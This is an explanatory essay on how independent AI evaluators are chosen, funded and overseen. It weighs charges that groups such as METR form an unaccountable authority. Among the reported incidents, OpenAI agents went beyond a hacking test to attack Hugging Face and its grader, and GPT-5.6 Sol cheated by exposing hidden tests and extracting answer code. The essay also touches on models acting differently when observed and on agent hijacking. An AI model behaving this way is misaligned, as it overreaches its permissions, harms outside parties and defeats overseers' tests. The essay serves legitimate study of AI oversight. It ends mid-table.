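# Independent AI evaluators: how to select, fund and oversee them without creating an unaccountable authority

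## What AI evaluators do and how they came to matter

AI evaluators test AI models, or examine how the companies that build them manage risk, and report what they find. Most of these companies are frontier developers, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that build the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier developers also test their own models. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that do similar work. The theory is that outsiders will think of tests the developer did not, and will have less reason to want a reassuring answer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes how lawmakers in California and elsewhere now want mandatory audits that rely on these evaluators, although they are only starting to understand the profession.

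### The work

Much of an evaluator's work is capability testing, which means giving a model questions or tasks in a dangerous field and measuring how well it performs. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model in this way before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that if a model turns out to be very capable in biology or hacking, its developer may add safeguards that make it decline certain requests from the general public.

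Behavioural testing examines what a model does with its abilities, particularly whether it lies or does things that nobody assigned to it. Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates models for safety risks, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo has split that question into four claims that it can check separately. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that the models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff used them, and that if a model did reason its way towards it, the reasoning would be detectable. Such testing is difficult because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the industry is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where they believe they are unobserved. Alex Mallen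 of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, is less pessimistic about the present. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not doing so to serve a long-term goal beyond it.

Evaluators also review developers' own safety practices. Developers publish system cards, which report test results when a model comes out, and some publish longer risk reports on the dangers of their models. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A review like this comes close to an audit, which checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, but the field mostly lacks such standards. Evaluators told NPR that no common rules govern how they work with the companies or what their reports include.

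### The organisations

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on evaluation, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit that began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and is involved in most of the events of 2026. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for the field. Goodfire is a research lab that works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

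Commercial firms also evaluate AI. The consulting company Accenture offers evaluation through its AI business, Faculty. Vals AI benchmarks models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that work with developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example of this work. CAISI's team tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites.

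### What an evaluator's word counted for before 2026

CAISI's findings were the kind a developer welcomes, since OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed. Findings that a developer would rather not hear are harder to handle, and the early evaluators had very few means of dealing with them.

In an early statement meant to clear up confusion about whether it was an auditor, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had let it test. It called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations and said they did not provide meaningful oversight, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and because there was no formal expectation that its results would inform a decision to release a model. Its access was also too limited for a proper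 evaluation. In the GPT-4 case, the testers never had the final version that OpenAI released, and they could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what abilities might emerge. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and fine-tuning.

METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluation, and that it would be happy for governments or others to do the auditing. That is a modest and fair position for an organisation with no mandate. It also means that when a developer mentioned outside testing in those years, readers could infer little beyond the fact that some testing had happened.

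According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators, and as of the end of September 2026 no law anywhere required it.

### July to November 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, went beyond their assigned task during a test of their hacking ability. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, that the targets had nothing to do with the task, and that the agents also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance.

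OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from another safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six. There were so many records that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement, they acknowledged in their report, was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones is hostile to OpenAI, which its parent organisation has sued, but the limits it lists come from the investigators. Still, outsiders had gone into a frontier developer after a serious failure and published what they found, which is much more than METR could have done with GPT-4.

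Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, mainly argues that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models, with evaluators checking that they do. Amodei asks every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and commits Anthropic to doing so whatever the others decide. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a period, with access to its internal systems. Under Anthropic's commitment, the team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning roughly whether models do what people intend. The alignment work would cover the training process as well as the finished model. As a precedent, Amodei cites banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work among a bank's employees.

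Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators described in Amodei's essay are to have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, with permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They may publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Amodei justifies the arrangement by admitting that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

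The evaluators' jobs are to verify, report and help assess, and none of these jobs gives them the power to stop anything. But elsewhere in the essay Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe, with third-party evaluators to confirm it. Evaluators would then have to judge whether the time was "adequate", which is a much larger question than whether a company followed its own rules.

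Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too. A few days later Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with Accenture, which already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

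On 29 September Donald Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, a check by outsiders, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. For the outside check, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The board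 committee receives the outsiders' reports and is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems.

This promise is narrower than Amodei's. The clauses on evaluators do not mention employee-like access, and they send the findings to the board but do not mention the public. The phrase "as intended" seems to let each company be measured against its own intentions. The accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

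METR's embedded team was the first to start work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic said on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and could publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The agreement followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic's other arrangements were at an earlier stage, with SecureBio having narrower access and Faculty's role still in preparation.

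OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months to pursue its question about subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and test the company's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and praises the choice of partners. But he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September, and he argues that the terms fall short of it. The wording of the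 two promises seems to support him, since the accord asks for an independent assessment, whereas Altman had offered employee-like access.

### Two opposite worries

One worry is that evaluators are too weak to contradict the companies that give them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written bills on AI auditing, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they need to be careful about what they say "because we want them to let us back in". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio's work on Astra supports his view. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five, and SecureBio got four.

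The other worry, that evaluators may become too powerful for anyone to contradict, comes from the role their sponsors have in mind for them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Under a law of that kind, an evaluator's judgement could help keep a product off the market. The people making that judgement would come from a few dozen organisations, and the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield told NPR that anyone with the expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under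 review.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, published in November, gives grounds for both worries. It examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed a threshold the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the trend down, and METR noted that the public version omitted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR could object to the redactions but could not undo them, and everyone else had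 to trust its reading of the hidden evidence.

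## The charge that evaluators are becoming an ideological authority

Amodei's September essay gave METR as an example of an organisation that could supply embedded evaluators, and within days critics on both the right and the left objected. Some thought METR was too close to Anthropic to judge the company fairly. Others thought it belonged to a movement with its own ideas about AI, and that Anthropic was helping the movement impose them on everyone else. If the second group is right, METR may be becoming an ideological authority, meaning a body whose judgements bind others but rest on contested values that it neither states nor has to defend.

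One version of this worry, the priesthood objection, is that a closed group of like-minded experts decides what is safe and nobody outside can check or overrule it. In print, writers have applied the word "priesthood" to groups other than evaluators. The blogger ashioyajotham (2026), in *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, uses it for Anthropic and, more broadly, for anyone who claims a special right to interpret and guard a dangerous technology. The Dossier, in a hostile article about the effective altruism movement, uses it for the people who choose which causes the movement's donors should support. Part of ashioyajotham's argument also applies to evaluators. If nobody knows how AI will develop, relying on one group's assumptions is risky, and several competing institutions are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

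The objection combines five claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Evaluators share one worldview.
- They share money and friendships with the people they judge.
- Outsiders cannot check their judgement.
- Their verdicts decide who may release a model.
- Nobody can remove or overrule them.

The comparison with a priesthood only works if evaluators issue binding verdicts that outsiders can neither check nor reverse, in which case their shared outlook would matter to everyone. Many think tanks consist of friends who agree with each other, and that does not make them authorities, since nobody has to do what they recommend. Courts do issue binding rulings, but the comparison does not fit them either, because they give reasons and the losing side can usually appeal.

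### The case against METR in September 2026

Much of the case concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. Its main causes are global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's long-term future. Its donors funded research on AI risk years before most governments took an interest. The movement's reputation suffered badly when a jury convicted one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

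The New York Post listed METR's personal ties, and The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated the list. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student. Its chief scientist and several other employees came from the University of Oxford, which the Post treated as a hub of the movement. The Blaze added that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Fortune (2025) had already reported the marriage and Karnofsky's move to Anthropic to work on safety strategy. The word "globalist" came from The Blaze, not the Post, and nothing on the Post's list supports it.

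David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticised METR in a post on X that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He mainly argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow down whenever they like without anyone's permission. He added that they already have good commercial reasons to do so, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer reliable models. He mentioned METR in one line, describing it as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Sacks also objected to having the same evaluators police competitors who are not even at the frontier.

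Sacks had made a related charge a year earlier, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. After many years of judging corporate claims, he thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said and that the quarrel was philosophical, about the nature of the technology. He may well be right, but the worry about evaluators remains, because people can sincerely hold contested values and still have no right to impose them.

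The political scientist Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their job only because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he says, evaluators would work beside people with the same skills and perhaps five times the pay, and would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it approved. Karpf and Sacks both deny that METR is independent, but Karpf wants the state to do much more, while Sacks wants to leave the matter largely to product liability and the market.

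### Documented ties and what critics infer from them

Most of the biographical facts seem sound. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, adds more, mainly about the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Barnes founded an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015. Hjalmar Wijk of METR had worked at two research groups linked to the movement. Ajeya Cotra, who is married to Christiano, had worked at Coefficient Giving and co-founded a student group for the movement at Berkeley. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from outside METR, had worked with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on effective altruism. METR now lists him among its technical staff.

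A former job at Coefficient Giving is some evidence of where a person's professional loyalties may lie, but an account on the movement's online forum, which the Review also counts, is very weak evidence. Cotra's marriage is a closer connection to Anthropic's leadership than most professions would ignore in someone who has publicly judged whether the company crossed one of its own thresholds, although her judgement went against the company.

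The Stanford Review infers from these connections that there was a "premeditated" campaign to win public support for slowing AI down, and that the investigators' report supplied its technical grounding. Its best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a public warning. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. This shows planning by Coxon and the newspaper, which is common when someone resigns in protest, but it does not show that METR was involved. The Review's own chronology also makes the investigators look less important. A congressman introduced a bill on 23 July in response to the Hugging Face attack, and 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July calling for a slowdown, both before the investigators published their report on 26 August. Infobae's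 *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), a more neutral account of the same ties, concludes that there is no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or takes part in a coordinated plan to capture regulation.

It is less clear how far the shared outlook extends beyond METR and its neighbours. Accenture, Vals AI and the government institutes have no obvious connection to effective altruism. Even the nonprofits and research labs disagree about basic matters such as money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, while METR refuses payment from AI companies. But this diversity offers little reassurance if most of the important work goes to one part of the field, and the most sensitive assignments have gone disproportionately to METR, which is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.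 The programme notes for ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* refer to "METR's monopoly on trust".

METR says on its website that AI systems will probably become able to do most of what humans can do, that humanity could lose control of them, and that the world therefore needs early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing. Even readers who find these views far-fetched can see what they are, so the complaint about unstated values is weaker than critics suggest.

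### Follow the money

The most elaborate accusation came from Bass (2026), a Substack author, in a post on X. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. The shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, Good Ventures funds most of a network of organisations that includes METR, so METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

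Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says it has not verified the claim, but it gives enough background to test parts of it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation, 0.8% of which is $7.7 billion. Bass's figure is therefore the highest that the Forbes estimate allows, although he presents it as the actual value.

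Moskovitz has confirmed that the shares are in his foundation and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures but works closely with it. Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists total assets of $10.1 billion but groups private investments under general headings, so it neither confirms nor refutes Bass's claim about the Anthropic stake.

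The step from the foundation to METR has the least support. METR publishes a list of funders that includes Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. The list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors. Some of Moskovitz's money could therefore reach METR. Even so, to establish a bias in METR's findings, Bass would also need to show that its researchers worry about the value of a distant donor's shares or that its funders reward it for protecting them, and he shows neither.

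Another problem with Bass's theory is that no finding by METR could count against it. If METR reported that Anthropic's models were dangerous, Bass could say it was feeding the fear that he believes drives Anthropic's business. If METR reported that the models were fairly safe, he could say it was protecting its donors' shares. METR might still have a conflict of interest, but its published conclusions cannot be evidence of one if any conclusion would fit the theory.

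METR's reply on money is fairly strong. It says that it lives on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models. In an earlier appeal for donations, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers and only up to half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the "conflicting incentives" to which METR was not immune. The present rule excludes those gifts, but a rule about donations can do little about evaluators who have old friends at the developers or hope to work there one day.

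### Why knowing more does not settle who decides

Suppose METR's staff understand the risks of AI better than their critics do. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that such knowledge would not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people are better at finding them, but he rejects the step from "she knows best" to "she should be in charge", which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know what is wrong with a patient and still need the patient's consent to operate.

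Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. A claim to superior wisdom rarely meets that condition, because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Education may well improve judgement, but educated people also differ from the rest of the population in class, background and much else, and these differences may bring biases that outweigh the benefit. Other citizens can reasonably suspect such biases even if nobody has identified them yet.

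This gives METR's critics a better argument than the one about Moskovitz's shares. They could argue that people from one movement, and often from a few universities and employers, may share blind spots, and that outsiders have a fair reason not to accept their rule. The critics could make this argument without showing that METR got anything wrong.

Estlund's argument is only about who may rule, though, and nobody has to obey a published report. It also does not count against experts empowered by a legislature. Aviation inspectors can ground an aircraft because elected representatives gave them that power and can take it away, so their authority does not rest on knowledge alone. The argument is strongest against evaluators who gain power gradually and informally, without anyone voting to give it to them.

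In *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001), Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, discusses two problems that experts pose for liberal democracy. Citizens are supposed to be able to argue as equals, which is difficult if some of them have knowledge that the others cannot assess. The state is also supposed to stay neutral between citizens' opinions, and it seems to abandon neutrality when it treats one group's opinions as knowledge. Turner responds by looking at who accepts an expert's authority, and why. Physicists have won broad public acceptance because people who cannot follow the mathematics can still see that the results work. Theologians have authority mainly within their own religion. Some experts address the public while subsidized by people who want their views to prevail, and others mainly advise officials, who may act on advice that the public has never accepted.

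METR does not fit neatly into one of these groups. People well outside the AI safety movement refer to its best-known measurement, of how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete on its own. Its judgements about catastrophic risk have no comparable record, because the catastrophes have not happened, and the people most inclined to trust those judgements tend to share METR's concerns already. METR also depends on donors, many of whom want society to take AI risk seriously. That does not make its findings false, but it explains why a sceptic would want other grounds for accepting them. If legislation required officials to rely on evaluators, METR's authority would come to depend on the officials' acceptance instead of the public's. On Turner's account, evaluators could earn wider trust by making more predictions that outsiders can later check.

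### When published advice becomes a gate

The best reply to this charge is that evaluators only publish information. METR says it publishes research and assessments so that "the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions", which leaves the decisions to others. If that is its whole role, METR has about as much authority as a newspaper, and Estlund's objection does not apply.

So far the record mostly supports this reply. The White House was the one to hold back a frontier model in June 2026. According to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, two White House offices worried about cyberattacks told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, having blocked Anthropic's Fable earlier that month for similar reasons. The government was to approve access customer by customer during the preview period. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and complains that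 it had no defined standards for what made a model safe to release. By contrast, Cotra's opinion that Anthropic had crossed its threshold did not oblige the company to do anything.

Advice can gain binding force when regulators write it into their rules, even if the advisers do nothing differently. Credit rating agencies have long described their ratings as opinions. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission used the ratings of recognised agencies in deciding how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators wrote ratings into their own rules. An agency's opinion could then determine what a regulated firm could afford to own. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress told federal agencies to remove such references from their rules.

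Law is the most direct way for this to happen to AI evaluators, though much depends on the drafting. A statute could forbid the release of a model unless an approved evaluator certifies it, which would let the evaluator block releases. Or it could require an evaluation and leave the decision to a government agency, as Amodei proposed in June. But an agency without enough experts of its own would find it hard to reject the evaluator's findings. The notes to ChinaTalk's programme mention $10 million for CAISI, whereas METR announced $71 million of new donations in six months. A law could also give evaluations too little weight. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Under such a bill, even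 a damning report might not stop a release.

Even without a ban on release, a government department or large bank could refuse to buy AI models that lack a favourable report from a recognised evaluator. The US government already does something similar with cloud computing, where companies that want to sell to federal agencies generally need a security assessment, usually by an accredited outside firm. A small AI developer might struggle to get an evaluator's time because there are so few evaluators. Sacks's complaint about evaluators policing companies behind the frontier has some force here.

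Insurance can work in a similar way. In the 1890s, insurers who wanted fewer fires backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Its mark began as a private opinion about a product, and today many retailers and local building codes in the United States require a mark from it or another recognised laboratory. If insurers covered AI developers only after an evaluation, and customers dealt only with insured developers, an unfavourable report could shut a company out of much of the market without a decision by any official.

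The press has much less power of this kind. A critical news story can embarrass a company and give legislators material, but the company can publish a rebuttal and release its model anyway. Designers of an evaluation scheme can therefore ask what a developer must do if it disagrees with an unfavourable report. The report is advice if the developer can explain its disagreement and carry on, but whatever the law calls the arrangement, the evaluator has power over the developer if the developer can't carry on until the evaluator changes its mind.

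### The opposite complaint, that evaluations give developers cover

Some people in the AI safety field, particularly those who want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, think evaluators are harmful because they have so little power. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if a bad result has consequences. With no law to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, the developer can take part in testing, look responsible, and then do as it likes. Evaluators also take up donations and talented people that might have gone into campaigning for such a law.

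These critics also think that evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They say that a company building something many experts consider potentially catastrophic should have to show that it is safe, whereas current evaluation practice lets the company continue until someone else shows that it is dangerous. When an evaluator finds no danger, the result can sound reassuring, even though current tests cannot establish that a model is safe. For example, according to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report in October but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low, which is the part a hurried reader will remember.

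Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who goes further and says that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Defenders of evaluation reply that laws and tests have to develop together. Legislators are reluctant to require something nobody knows how to do, and making an existing practice compulsory is easier than inventing one in a statute. Defenders can point out that California, New York and the EU have all passed laws on advanced AI while evaluators were building up their methods. They also say that personal links between overseers and industry are normal in fields such as finance, which few outsiders understand. These points are reasonable, but they justify voluntary evaluation mainly as preparation for stronger oversight. If that oversight never arrives, the critics will have been right that voluntary evaluation served as cover.

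Who should bear the burden of proof is a question of values, which no one can settle by measurement alone. An evaluator who reports only that a test found no danger leaves that question open, and the developer will usually answer it in its own favour.

### Which of the five claims hold in late 2026

The evidence supports the claim that METR and the nonprofits closest to it share a worldview, but not that evaluators in general do. It also supports the claim about friendships and shared careers. METR denies that AI companies pay it directly, and nobody has produced evidence that they do. An indirect link through Moskovitz's foundation is possible but unproven.

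The claim that outsiders cannot check evaluators' judgement is partly true. Anyone can examine and dispute what METR publishes, but not what Anthropic redacted from its November report. METR also withholds some information about itself. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only certain people inside METR may see, and the policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets. Much of this secrecy is justified, because no company would let in an organisation that leaked. But a sceptic who wants to know how METR deals with Anthropic must partly rely on METR's own account.

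Evaluators' verdicts do not currently decide who may release a model. Developers decide, except in June, when the White House did. The claim that evaluators decide is the part of the charge most likely to become true, because Amodei's proposals and several of the bills under discussion would give evaluations more weight.

Developers can easily overrule METR today by ignoring it. Gyges adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. METR's donors could also end its work by withdrawing their money. Neither the public nor its elected officials can remove METR from its role, because no public body put it there. The companies METR evaluates and the donors who fund it therefore have the most power over it.

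## Deciding what evaluators may decide

Whoever sets up an evaluation scheme should settle how much power the evaluators will have before choosing them. A scheme could give them any of four powers:

- Measuring, for example reporting that a model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks.
- Estimating risk, for example concluding that the model would give criminals little extra help.
- Judging acceptability, which means saying whether that much risk is worth taking.
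- Permitting or blocking a release.

### The authority that each power needs

Evaluators don't need a mandate from voters to measure a model, because a published result binds nobody. When they test with the developer's consent, they should only have to explain their methods so that others can criticise them. But if a law requires developers to give evaluators access, the evaluators are exercising public power, and legislators should specify what they may use it for.

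Estimating risk takes more judgement. After evaluating OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called it a "low-risk incremental improvement" with regard to two dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves and escape human control. Tests alone can't establish that a risk is low, so METR combined a measurement of the model's abilities with its earlier analysis of similar models and its view that OpenAI had changed nothing critical in how it built or trained this one. Experts are better placed than legislators to make such estimates, and they can do so without a mandate as long as other experts are free to disagree in public. But if a government agency acts on an estimate, it should first approve the main assumptions, because it will have to answer for them.

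Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people would gain from the release, what they might lose, and whether those who gain are also those who might lose. Experts cannot settle this by studying the model. The standard should therefore come from a legislature, or from an agency that answers to one, and evaluators can apply it if it is clear enough. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed private verifiers would evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks "actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". If neither the act nor an agency specifies the bounds, the verifiers will have to set them case by case, and Congress will have given away a decision it may have meant to keep. Amodei's idea that evaluators should confirm that companies take "adequate" time has the same weakness.

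Blocking a release is coercion, so the power to do it needs a statute, stated grounds, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and a way for elected representatives to take the power back. Most legislatures would do better to give this power to an agency, as Amodei proposed in June, and have evaluators advise the agency.

Within a single report, evaluators can easily move from measuring a model towards deciding whether it is acceptable. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported measurements, then judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It added that it did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI wrote that threshold, so METR was not deciding what is acceptable. But a hurried reader could take the statement as METR's own assurance that the model was safe enough.

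### Values in the measurement itself

Evaluators have to make value judgements even to produce a measurement. Letting them only measure would therefore avoid the worst problems, but it would not keep them out of politics entirely.

Somebody has to choose which dangers to test for. An evaluator who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend it on fraud or harm to children. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR focused much more on what the model could do than on whether it would behave as people intend, because it thought ability was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. That view is reasonable, but METR had to adopt it before measuring anything. The French government's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This is good advice, and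 following it means somebody's priorities shape the test from the beginning.

Evaluators also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance. If a model fails a task, it may be unable to do it, or the tester may have given up too soon. More elicitation takes time and money, while less raises the chance of missing a dangerous ability, so deciding when to stop means judging which is worse. Deadlines can also limit testing. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra to fit the few days it had.

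Government institutes treat these matters as choices that evaluators must make and explain. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance agreed by institutes from ten members, including the EU. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's objectives, improve elicitation over repeated attempts, and keep scoring criteria comparable. Scoring caused METR the most trouble, although it sounds like the most mechanical of the three.

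### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

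The measure is less reliable for the strongest models. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a horizon much longer than that is based on very little data.

METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests METR was going to run on its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

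METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
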